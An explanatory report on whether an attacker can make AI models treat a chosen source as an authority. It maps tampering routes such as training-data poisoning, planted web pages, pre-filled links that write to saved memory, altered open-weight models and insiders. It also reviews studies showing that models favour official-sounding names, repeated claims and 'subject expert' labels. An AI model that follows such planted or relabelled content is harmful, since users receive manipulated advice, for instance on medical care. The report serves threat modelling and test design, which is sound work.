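# Can an attacker make an AI model treat a chosen source as an authority?

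## Where a model's claims come from and who can change them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to look up facts and to choose doctors, lawyers and products. The assistants answer in plain statements, often with a publisher's name attached.

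Computer-security researchers study how an outsider might change those statements. Much of their work concerns planted claims, which are particular statements that an attacker has caused a model to assert. A model defers to a source, such as a website, newspaper, agency or person, when it accepts a claim because that source makes it, whatever the claim says. "Accepts" here means only that the model answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. Source deference would be more useful to an attacker than a single planted claim, because the model would also accept each new claim the attacker published through that source. Whether an attacker can cause source deference depends first on how a model comes to assert anything.

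### Training and weights

Most of what a model can state without looking anything up comes from pretraining. The developer collects a huge amount of text and has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This process doesn't check whether the text is true. If a thousand pages state that a clinic leads its field, the model becomes likely to repeat the claim, even if one press office wrote them all.

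A large model has billions of numbers called weights, which stay fixed after training until somebody trains the model further or edits it. Researchers call what a model has memorised in its weights parametric knowledge, the term used in *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025). The weights include no index of which page each fact came from.

Models are trained on large amounts of outside text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources were Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own crawler, partners, private datasets, chats of users who had not opted out, and text generated for training by other models, including GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports the same size range and a similar mixture, with web pages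 crawled as late as July 2026. Both companies filter what they collect. They describe their crawled sources by type, such as reference sites and technical repositories, so an outsider cannot tell from the summaries whether a particular page was included.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of data, and it turns a predictor of web text into an assistant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual sequence, in which the model first trains on conversations with ideal answers. A second model, which has learned from human comparisons, then scores the first model's outputs, and training reinforces the high-scoring ones. Companies that build on somebody else's model often fine-tune it again for their own use.

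### What the model reads before it answers

All of that happens before anyone asks a question. When someone does, the model receives an input, or context, which is one long sequence of tokens containing all the information it can use for that answer apart from its weights. The user's question is usually a small part of the context.

The context normally opens with a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which users rarely see. An operator is a company that builds a product on a model. The constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude distinguishes operators from Anthropic and from end users, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI calls operators "developers" and reserves the word "system" for its own messages.

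In retrieval, software queries a search engine or database, fetches documents and adds passages from them to the context before the model answers. Stored memory adds notes that the assistant saved in earlier conversations. Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant has this feature, says these notes can include personal preferences, details of past projects and explicit instructions, such as one to cite sources when summarising.

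NIST traces many of the security problems of language-model products to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. Developers try to compensate for this in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Under this ranking, quoted text, attachments and the output of tools such as a web browser have no authority unless a higher-ranked party grants it, so the model should treat an instruction in a web page as information.

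That ranking covers which instructions the assistant should follow, but it leaves a good deal open about which claims it should believe, because the purpose of a search is to find information. The assistant should not treat a web page's instruction to recommend a clinic as a command. But if the page also claims that the clinic has treated four hundred patients, that claim is evidence, and the assistant has to decide how much weight to give it.

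It is hard to predict what a model will do when evidence in its context contradicts what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several results that seem incompatible. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues substituted names in a passage and found that models kept to the trained answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that contradicted their training, and the models followed the passage 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that models with 50 to 100 passages in the context gave memorised answers in fewer than 3.6% of cases. The paper attributes the difference between the first two results to the quality of the evidence, which is plausible because a passage with one name swapped may read oddly. But according to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), Xie's group also found that models strongly favour the answers they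 learned in training when the context contains evidence on both sides.

*Task Matters* (2025) reports that the harm from a conflict between the text and the model's trained knowledge also depends on the task. The harm is small when the task only requires copying an answer from the text and large when it requires knowledge, even if the instructions say which source to use. Longer contexts also seem to counteract the effect of adding more passages. In the tests of *Harnessing the Unseen*, models relied on their trained knowledge more often as the context grew. No component inside the model obviously controls which source it follows. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads promote the context and others the trained answer, but they can swap roles after a slight change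 in the conflict.

Training data contains little text about rare diseases, so fetched pages probably influence a model's answers about them more than usual. This is a fairly loose inference from these results.

### One question, followed through

Suppose a father asks a health app which clinic to trust for his daughter's rare metabolic disease. The app runs on a language model and can search the web. Text or numbers from outside enter at these points:

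1. Long before the question, crawlers collected pages about the disease, perhaps hospital sites, a patients' forum and some press releases. Pretraining turned them into small changes in the weights.
2. During fine-tuning, people wrote or compared medical answers. If they favoured answers that cited university hospitals, the model may have picked up the habit.
3. The company behind the app may have downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can copy and run. In that case the numbers themselves came from a stranger, in a file that nobody can read through for errors.
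4. The father opens the app, and its software places the operator's system prompt in the context. It might include a list of partner hospitals.
5. Saved memories follow. One says where the family lives. Another, from a conversation in spring, might name a website that the assistant should rely on.
6. Then comes the father's message. He probably typed it, but a link can open an assistant with a message already filled in, and people paste in text that they found elsewhere.
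7. The model writes a search query. A search engine, which a different company may run, decides which pages come back, and the software copies parts of them into the context, sometimes with readers' comments attached.

The assistant then names a clinic. It may also save a new memory from the exchange, and the developer may use the chat in later training if the father's settings allow it.

These entry points differ greatly in how many people they affect. A change to the weights affects everyone who uses that copy of the model, and a system prompt affects one product's customers. A web page affects anyone whose question leads the model to fetch it. A saved memory affects only one person, but it may change the answers that person gets on many subjects.

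### Who can write where

Security researchers sort attackers by what they can reach. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes seven kinds of attacker. NIST lists four capabilities: control of the training data, control of the documents a model reads at run time, control of the model's parameters, and query access. Someone who can only send queries from his own account mostly changes his own answers. Four kinds of attacker matter for steering other people's assistants towards a source.

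| Attacker | Can write to | Cannot write to |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who only publishes on the web | Their own pages, and posts or comments on sites that accept them; through these, the text that searches fetch and the text that crawlers collect for training | The weights, the system prompt or the user's message; the search ranking and the training filters, which decide whether a page gets through. Saved memory only if the assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a page |
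| Someone who gets a user to click or paste something | That user's message; through it, that user's saved memory | The weights, the system prompt, other users' conversations and memories |
| Someone who distributes altered open-weight models | Every weight in the copy they distribute, and the files that come with it | Other people's copies, and models that developers run on their own servers; the system prompt, documents and memories that the company running the copy adds later |
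| An insider or operator | Operator: the system prompt, search settings and document collection of its own product, sometimes a fine-tuned version of the model. Insider at the developer: training data, weights and configuration, as far as their access goes | Operator: the developer's original weights and higher-ranking rules. Insider: other people's websites, and whatever needs a colleague's approval |

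The row for the web publisher covers two different attacks. The first targets what a model retrieves, such as this week's search results. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants that use tools, assumes this kind of attacker, who can write retrieved text and tool outputs but cannot change the system prompt, the weights or the training data. The second takes longer, because it works through training. A crawler may collect the publisher's page as training data, and the page then influences the next model's weights. NIST describes a shortcut to the second attack. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. Whoever publishes the list can counter this by providing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the original files that people can use to check the copies they download.

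Under OpenAI's ranking, unquoted text in a user's message carries the user's authority, while the same text on a website carries none. An attacker could therefore gain that authority by getting a user to click a link that pre-fills a message to the assistant. Companies have already used such links to try to make assistants remember them as trusted sources. OpenAI asks its models to guess where pasted material begins and ends and to treat it as quoted, especially when the user may not have noticed an instruction inside it.

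An open-weight model comes in a package that includes more than its weights. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that an adapter, a small add-on set of weights, can change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights, and that someone can tamper with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The distributor still has to persuade somebody to use the package, and cannot control what input the model receives afterwards.

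Operators and insiders share a row because both start with legitimate access. The operator of the health app can openly put partner hospitals in the system prompt under a contract, and whether that counts as an attack depends largely on what the father knows about it. An employee of the developer or its cloud provider may have much deeper access. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists configuration files, the model's parameters and the model itself among the things such a person could change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend separation of duties, audit logs and approval workflows against this attacker. The four kinds of attacker can overlap, since an outsider who steals an employee's password has an insider's access.

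### The five premises

An attacker needs more than the ability to add text to a model's sources. Suppose the owner of a clinic wants AI assistants to defer to the clinic's website on everything about a particular disease. The claim that the owner can make them do so depends on five premises all being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), there would be about a 33% chance that all five were true.

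1. The attacker has access. The owner can write to at least one of the entry points above, at a price worth paying. For the training route a published page is not yet access, because a crawler has to find the page and the developer's filters have to let it pass.

2. The change takes hold. After the tampering, the model answers differently from how it would have answered otherwise. The owner's text has to prevail over other pages in the context, over what the weights already hold, and over any training that teaches the model to disregard instructions from web pages.

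3. It spreads to the source's other claims. The website publishes something new, for instance about the right dose of a drug, which the owner never planted anywhere. The model then accepts it more readily than it would accept the same sentence under another clinic's name. If this premise fails, the owner has planted claims and nothing more. Microsoft raises the possibility of an even wider spread, in which an assistant that has come to treat a site as authoritative extends the trust to strangers' comments there.

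4. It lasts. A page works for as long as searches return it, and a saved memory until the user deletes it or the product changes. A change to the weights has to survive further fine-tuning, and it ends for most users when the developer replaces the model.

5. It goes unnoticed. The father, the app's operator and the model's developer are all in a position to catch the change, and they see different things. He sees the answer and perhaps a list of saved memories, the operator sees its own prompts and logs, and the developer can examine the training data and the weights.

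## What it means to treat a source as an authority

Suppose the owner of a clinic has tampered with an assistant so that it tells people the clinic leads its field. A tester needs a more exact definition of deference to find out whether the assistant defers to the clinic's website or only repeats a planted claim. Philosophers of law developed most of the necessary ideas while trying to explain how an order differs from advice.

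### Authority over conduct and over belief

In *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (1997), the Spanish translation of a 1982 essay, H. L. A. Hart starts from Hobbes's remark that a person who gives a command expects the hearer to obey for no reason other than the commander's will. Hart calls such a reason peremptory, because the commander wants it to replace the hearer's own deliberation rather than count as one strong reason among others. The word comes from Roman law, where it marked steps in a case that shut off further argument. A command is also content-independent. An officer can order a soldier to march, dig or keep quiet, and although these orders have nothing in common, he intends each one as a reason to do what it says.

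Hart extends both ideas to belief. A scientist can't oblige anyone to believe her, but people who regard her as an authority on astrophysics take whatever she says on the subject as a reason to believe it, without weighing the arguments for and against.

Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* illustrates the idea with a parent who tells a child to go to bed. If the parent says "eat your peas" instead, the child has an equally strong reason to obey. If a stranger tells the child to go to bed, the reason disappears. So a reason is content-independent when changing the content changes only what it is a reason for, not whether it exists or how strong it is. Adams discusses reasons for acting but thinks the account would work equally well for reasons to believe.

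Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, focused on how authority replaces reasons. He wrote that an authority's requirement is a reason "not to be added to all other relevant reasons" but one that "should replace some of them" (quoted in Himma, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*). Roughly, he thought authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by working things out themselves. In *The Problem of Authority*, he later modified parts of this account and defended it against critics.

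In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) applies Raz's account to belief. She argues that if someone is an authority for me, the fact that they believe something replaces my other reasons for or against believing it. Raz had written only of replacing some of them. Her book *Epistemic Authority* adds the condition of content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed something else, I would have had a reason to believe that instead.

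Other philosophers doubt that people should discard their own reasons so completely. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that this policy has problematic results, and *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) rejects it as a general rule. A nurse who hears a specialist's opinion about a drug has some evidence of her own, and ignoring it seems wasteful. Dougherty sees nothing mysterious in the authority of experts, which he thinks depends on their beliefs being likely enough to be true.

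### Which parts apply to a model

Content-independence is the easiest part to test, because a tester can change the claim and the source separately. Under a definition based on it, a model defers to a source within a field if attributing a claim to that source makes the model more likely to accept the claim, and if this effect is about the same size for any claim in the field, including claims the model has not encountered before. Deference in this sense comes in degrees.

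The definition does not require the source's word to replace every other reason for the model's answer, which would be hard to establish from behaviour. A tester could add evidence against the claim and see whether the answer changes. If replacement were complete, the evidence should make no difference. But a model that gave the source enormous weight would behave almost the same way, so the test can rule out complete replacement more easily than it can confirm it.

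Some of the philosophy doesn't carry over to models, at least not in a form anyone can check. Zagzebski's justification for believing an authority rests on a person's own conscientious judgement, and Hart distinguishes recognising authority from a mere habit of obedience. A model's answers don't settle whether it does anything comparable. Asking the model whom it trusts doesn't settle this either. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, models' stated views of credibility reversed the preference they showed when answering questions.

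### Three tests

The simplest test of whether a model treats a source as an authority is to attribute the same content to a different source. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, did this with multiple-choice questions in five languages. They picked one wrong option for each question and told four models that somebody had chosen it. They then counted how often the models switched to that option after first answering correctly without the hint. The models switched in 41.1% of cases when the prompt said "a subject expert" had chosen it, and in 12.5% when the prompt said most people who had seen the question had. The wrong option was the same in both prompts, so its plausibility can't explain the gap. Ravikiran and Vohra point out that the two hints differed by more than the label, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

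A test that attributes a single set of claims to different sources can also mislead. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) had six models rate obscure New Age statements in two prompt formats. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and format, the models rated the statements more credible when they came from a spiritual leader than from a scientist. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models rated them more credible from the scientist in ten combinations. A tester who used only the New Age statements might have concluded that these models defer to spiritual leaders in general.

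That is why a second test presents new claims from the source. In another of Guan's experiments, for example, two people in a fictional village forecast river levels for twenty weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other 10. The models saw the full record and then rated explanations of unrelated events, such as that conditions in the goat pens caused a recurring fever. The prompts never revealed the true cause. Five of the six models rated the natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher on a 100-point scale when the better forecaster endorsed them than when the worse one did.

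To study an attack, the tester should write the new claims after the tampering, so that nobody could have planted them. It also helps to have the clinic recommend raising the dose of a drug in half the trials and lowering it in the other half. A model that defers to the clinic will tend to follow both recommendations, while a model that only holds a planted claim about the dose will not.

The third test measures how strongly the model defers to the source by setting it against a rival source or against what the model already knows. If the clinic and a rival disagree and the model favours neither, and it treats the rival as right nine times in ten, then it treats the clinic as right nine times in ten too. Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment includes this kind of conflict, because every switch they counted was away from an answer the model had earlier got right. They warn that the model may have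 got some of those answers right by luck. All three tests need an untampered copy of the model for comparison, since the model may have favoured the source before any tampering.

### The arithmetic for a yes-or-no claim

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps show the difference between deference and a planted claim. For example, before reading anything, the model might give a probability of 0.10, called the prior, to the claim that a certain drug is safe for children with the disease. Then a source affirms the claim.

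Let r be the chance that the source is right, and assume that this chance is the same whether the true answer is yes or no. If the claim is true, the source affirms it with probability r. If the claim is false, the source affirms it with probability 1 − r. The ratio of these two numbers tells the model how far to move:

posterior odds = prior odds × r / (1 − r)

A probability of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9. If r is 0.5, the source does no better than chance, the multiplier is 1, and the probability stays at 0.10. If r is 0.9, the multiplier is 9, the odds become 1 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.50. If r is 0.99, the multiplier is 99, the odds become 11 to 1, and the probability rises to about 0.92.

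Now suppose a rival source with an r of 0.9 denies the claim. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, the denial divides the odds by 9, from 11:1 to 11:9, and the probability falls to 0.55. So even a model that treats a source as right 99% of the time can end up close to undecided after one other fairly trusted source contradicts it.

The next table applies the same formula to claims with different priors.

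| Prior probability | After a source with r = 0.5 affirms it | With r = 0.9 | With r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

An attacker who plants a claim changes one prior. He might raise the prior that the drug is safe from 0.10 to 0.90, and the model would then lean towards that claim whoever made it, but unrelated claims on the clinic's website would become no more credible. Raising the clinic's r from 0.9 to 0.99 instead would multiply the odds of everything the clinic affirms by a further factor of 11, including claims that nobody has written yet.

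This fixed multiplier is a numerical version of Adams's idea that a content-independent reason keeps its weight when the content changes. The model can still reject a claim that the source affirms. A claim with a prior of one in a million has a probability of only about one in ten thousand after a source with an r of 0.99 affirms it. Adams gives a similar example, in which a cup was a present from a loved one. That is a reason to drink from the cup whatever it holds, but the danger would outweigh that reason if the cup held poison.

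Language models don't necessarily reason this way. Ravikiran and Vohra also told the models that the source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma-4-31B-it switched in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases, respectively. Qwen3-32B switched in 27.3%, 28.2% and 25.9%, so the stated figure made almost no difference. GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%. Their questions had several options, so the yes-or-no formula doesn't apply directly, but a model that used the stated reliability should still switch more often as that figure rises. Perhaps a model such as Gemma would be easier to manipulate through a source's apparent reliability. That depends on whether models treat a reliability figure in the prompt the same way as an impression of reliability formed in training, which this experiment didn't examine.

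### Four things that look similar

If an attacker plants the claim that a clinic leads its field, the assistant can appear to defer to the clinic's website when the website happens to make the same claim. Changing the stated source shows the difference, because an assistant with the planted claim will agree just as readily when the claim is attributed to a hospital or an anonymous forum.

Search ranking can produce a similar impression. If a search engine keeps returning the clinic's page first, the assistant will keep using it, perhaps because it has little else to read. The ranking affects which claims reach the model but doesn't change r. A tester can bypass the search engine by putting the clinic's page and a rival's page into the context together, then swapping the names.

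An instruction to cite the clinic is closer to the commands that Hart began with. An operator might put it in the system prompt, and the assistant would then name the clinic in every answer because it was obeying the operator. To find out whether the assistant also believes the clinic, the tester can drop the request for citations and ask something whose answer depends on the clinic's claim, such as how many tablets a child of a given weight needs. An instruction to trust the clinic is different because following it could change the assistant's answer to that question.

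Trust based on a good record is harder to distinguish from blind trust, because both lead the model to accept claims on the source's word and both appear in the formula as a high r. But trust based on a record should fall if the record gets worse, so a tester can keep the source's name and change its record. Guan did something close to this by varying which of the two forecasters' names had the better record, so a preference for one name couldn't account for the results. An attacker would want the model to have a high r for the clinic whether or not the clinic's record justifies it.

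### Hard cases

An assistant that writes, "The clinic's website recommends 10 mg, but I couldn't confirm this and would ask a specialist," has cited the clinic without deferring to it much. An assistant can also calculate a dose from the clinic's figure without mentioning where the figure came from, which would be deference without a citation. Counting citations would misjudge both cases. It is more useful to check how the model uses the claim in later reasoning, which is part of what researchers mean by belief depth.

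A model might defer to a source on medicine but not on politics. The definition allows for this because a source can have a different r in each field, much as Hart limited the astrophysicist's authority to her subject. Guan's models showed this kind of limit. The five that carried the forecasters' records over to natural causes added at most 5.8 points for spiritual ones, such as the claim that spirits of the burial ground caused the fever. This may be partly because the models gave spiritual claims almost no credence to begin with, though the gap remained in four of the five when Guan had them answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist.

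The sixth model, Llama-3.3-70B, used the records for new river forecasts but hardly at all for other natural causes. This raises the question of how narrow a source's field of authority can be. If a model accepts a clinic's claims about only one drug, and only when the clinic says the drug is safe, little distinguishes deference from a planted claim. A reasonable minimum is that the field includes new claims and that the model would also give weight to the source if the source said the opposite.

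Some models may accept whatever they read, including the clinic's new claims, but they would accept a stranger's claims just as easily, so they don't defer to the clinic in particular. Hart notes that people may comply with an order only because they were already inclined to do what it says. Similarly, a model may accept nine out of ten claims on a hospital's website because it learned the same facts elsewhere. In a careless experiment, both kinds of model could appear to defer to the source without any attack.

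### When deference is warranted

Most people have to rely on others for nearly everything they know about medicine, and a language model with patchy training data on a rare disease may be in a similar position. By Zagzebski's standard, a person is justified in believing an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out themselves. A developer can apply this standard without the conscientious judgement by comparing how often the assistant is right when it follows the source and when it relies on its own knowledge. If a drug regulator's dosing tables are more accurate than the assistant's memory, the assistant should usually follow the tables.

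By that standard, Ravikiran and Vohra's results don't prove that the models deferred too much. They note that a source that is right 90% of the time is potential evidence, even if the experimenters assigned it a wrong answer. Whether a model should switch answers depends on how sure it was before and how reliable the source really is.

Hart distinguishes being an authority from being regarded as one. A person is an authority only if their superior knowledge makes it reasonable to believe what they say, but people can mistakenly regard anyone as one. Deference is a fault when the model treats a source as more reliable in a field than it actually is. A model can also err by ignoring a source that is better informed than the model.

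A model also goes wrong if r doesn't fall when the source makes mistakes. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the clinic is right 99% of the time and that it is right only half the time. If one of its claims turns out to be false, the probability that it is right 99% of the time should drop from 50% to about 2%. It would then take six confirmed claims to bring that probability back above 50%. A model that kept treating the clinic as 99% reliable after several errors would be deferring to the clinic's name regardless of its record.

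Tampering could, by luck, give the assistant the right amount of trust in the clinic. The clinic may know more about the disease than anyone else, and the father may get better advice because of the tampering. But the assistant would trust the clinic because the owner had access to the assistant, not because of any evidence about the clinic, so the same method would have worked for a clinic that gave dangerous advice.

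## The source preferences models already have

Language models already give some sources more weight than others, so an attacker could benefit from publishing under a trusted name without changing the model. How much the attacker gains depends on how strong these preferences are and whether a name alone triggers them.

Early experiments disagreed about whether models trust a text more when it looks credible. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presented false statements, such as that water is highly toxic, in the style of tweets, blog posts, news reports and research papers. The more credible the style, the more often ChatGPT and two open models answered related questions wrongly. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models pairs of contradictory web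 texts with the addresses removed. Adding scientific references to a text either had no effect or made models slightly less likely to side with it, while adding a line stating that the text was about the question made them much more likely to. The results may differ partly because Bian's models read a single text, while Wan's had to choose between two. Neither experiment kept the text fixed and changed only the name of the source.

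### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert did that with 13 open-weight models. They took descriptions of fictional people, buildings, events and so on, and changed one detail in each, such as a date of birth. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims that were about equally plausible, and no model's training data could show which was right. Each prompt contained both versions as tables and a question with two possible answers. Some prompts attributed the tables to invented sources (government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals).

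Schuster and colleagues define source preference as a difference between two probabilities:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

C is the prompt with table A, table B and no sources. P(A | C) is the probability that the model gives the answer in table A, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. C′ is the same prompt with table A attributed to one source and table B to another. Subtracting P(A | C) from P(A | C′) removes any preference for answer A that the model already had. A positive result means that adding the sources made answer A more likely, so the first source had more influence than the second. The researchers averaged the result over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position.

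SP compares two sources without showing how far the model trusts either. Suppose a model starts at a probability of 0.50 and treats a government agency as right 90% of the time and a social media user who contradicts it as right 80% of the time. Under the formula from the previous section, the agency multiplies the odds of its claim by 9 and the user divides them by 4, so the probability rises to 0.69 and SP is 0.19. Other pairs of reliabilities would give the same SP.

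All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over a claim without one. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model also leaned towards newspapers with a higher stated circulation and users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", 11 models produced the same ranking.

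These results come fairly close to source deference, because the claims were new to the models and the experimenters assigned them to sources without regard to content. The agencies and newspapers were also fictional, so the models can't have learned their track records and must have been responding to the kind of name. An attacker might therefore get some benefit from a name that merely sounds like a public registry.

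The ranking was consistent, but some of the gaps were small. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, a government agency's advantage was only 3.4 percentage points over a social media user, compared with 29.6 points over an unattributed claim.

### Repetition

The same experiments show that models can favour a weak source over a strong one when the weak source's information is repeated. Schuster and colleagues compared one government table with two identical tables, each from a different social media user. All 13 models now favoured the users, with an average shift of 33.9 points. When the researchers put both users' names on a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government. When one user supplied the same table twice, the shift was 30.0 points and the models again favoured the user.

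A second source can be good evidence if it is independent of the first. A user who repeats a claim adds no evidence, but the repetition influenced the models almost as much as a second user's table did. Most of the effect seems to come from the repeated text. An attacker can exploit this easily, since posting a claim twice is easier than acquiring a reputation.

People also tend to find a claim truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The effect is less uniform in models than the results above suggest. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four small models rate posts in a simulated social network. Gemma-3-4B rated repeated claims as more truthful. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated posts higher on every quality, so the effect wasn't specific to truth. Llama-3.1-8B showed a small increase for truth and decreases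 for the other qualities, and GPT-5-nano showed no increase and was mildly sceptical of repeated posts. The three open models were also among the 13 in Schuster's study, where they all followed the repeated table. Repetition may matter more when a model has to choose between two answers than when it rates a single claim.

### Real names

Attackers would usually want to borrow a real reputation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers with the names of real news outlets, journals and shops. Each model saw two items with the same meaning under different names and was asked to choose the better one, for example the news story with the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would choose each name about half the time.

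Several models, particularly the larger ones, strongly preferred certain sources, and their choices also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for papers on health and medicine, but 19% for papers on computer vision. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. In the previous section's terms, each source has a separate r for each field. An attacker who wants to mislead people about a rare disease would do better to use a medical journal's name than a more famous name from another field.

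Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models still favoured those outlets' names, even on articles from right-leaning outlets.

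It isn't clear where these preferences come from. How often an outlet appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text didn't explain its ranking. Fox News ranked low even though it appeared more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. Two models built on the same base model also had markedly different preferences, which suggests that fine-tuning plays some part.

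These experiments measure which articles a model chooses, not whether it believes them, so they test for something weaker than deference. The choice still matters because a model can only pass on the claims it selects.

### Agents that search for themselves

In real searches, a model may choose a website because it prefers that source or because the site's offer is better. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers to 12 agents, which are models that can take actions such as running searches. The agents searched the live web and chose from what they found.

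A second model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the result's source. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements but came from different sites. They showed each list in every rotation, so each item appeared once in each position, and compared two items only when they had occupied the same position. They used these comparisons to calculate a rating for each site, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. The method depends on the second model's judgements, which agreed with human judgements about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

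Every agent preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains, and they mostly agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other. They call it an inversion when the agent selects the worse item.

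| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | Median inversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These rates count only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. Being on an avoided site hurt more than being on a preferred site helped, so an attacker who publishes on a site that models avoid may gain more from looking neutral than from looking prestigious.

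The sites' names account for at least part of this. When the researchers restored names and addresses they had hidden, preferred sites scored 5.8 points higher on average and avoided sites 5.9 points lower. In most models, the web address alone produced over 80% of the change. In a separate test with pairs of equally suitable items, the researchers swapped the sources but kept the titles and descriptions. Depending on the model, it was 19 to 65 points more likely to choose the same product under a preferred shop's name. The effect was smaller for academic papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (3 to 24 points), and for hotels it was not statistically reliable in three models.

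### Unnamed experts

Some of the strongest effects came from labels that named nobody. In the audit by Ravikiran and Vohra, described in the previous section, the words "a subject expert" made models abandon correct answers more often than any other label. The models differed greatly, as the rates of switching to the wrong option show:

| Model | "Another AI assistant" | "A student" | "Most people" | "A subject expert" |
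|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 11.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 37.0% |

Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often an irrelevant sentence made a model switch to the same wrong option, so the smallest figures may be noise. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Qwen followed a student almost as often as an expert, which is consistent with it following a source about equally often whether the prompt described the source as right 20% or 90% of the time. Claude followed the source 2.6% of the time when its stated reliability was 20%, 2.1% at 50% and 20.3% at 90%. Gemma's rate also rose with stated reliability, by much more. Claiming a high success rate would therefore help an attacker a great deal with Gemma, somewhat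 with Claude and not at all with Qwen, which can be misled without such a claim.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) found larger effects with a note saying that a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, a single note overturned between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers, and more authoritative wording overturned more. Search tools and other software often present information to models in a similar way, so anyone who controls how a source is labeled can strongly influence the answer.

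### Inside the models

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) studied vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Liao and Cao made screenshots of news articles, changed only the masthead, and asked the models whether each showed "a credible, trustworthy news source". For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of a yes ranged from about 550 to 1 for the *New York Times* to about 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*. The model ranked the eight outlets in much the same order as Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets (a rank correlation of 0.88). The order was similar when the model saw a logo with no readable name.

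To find where the model forms this judgement, Liao and Cao copied its internal numbers from its run on one screenshot into its run on another, one layer (a stage of processing) at a time. Copying made almost no difference in the early layers, but at layers 19 to 21 of 28 it began to transfer the first outlet's credibility to the second run. A model from a different family showed the same change at about the same relative depth.

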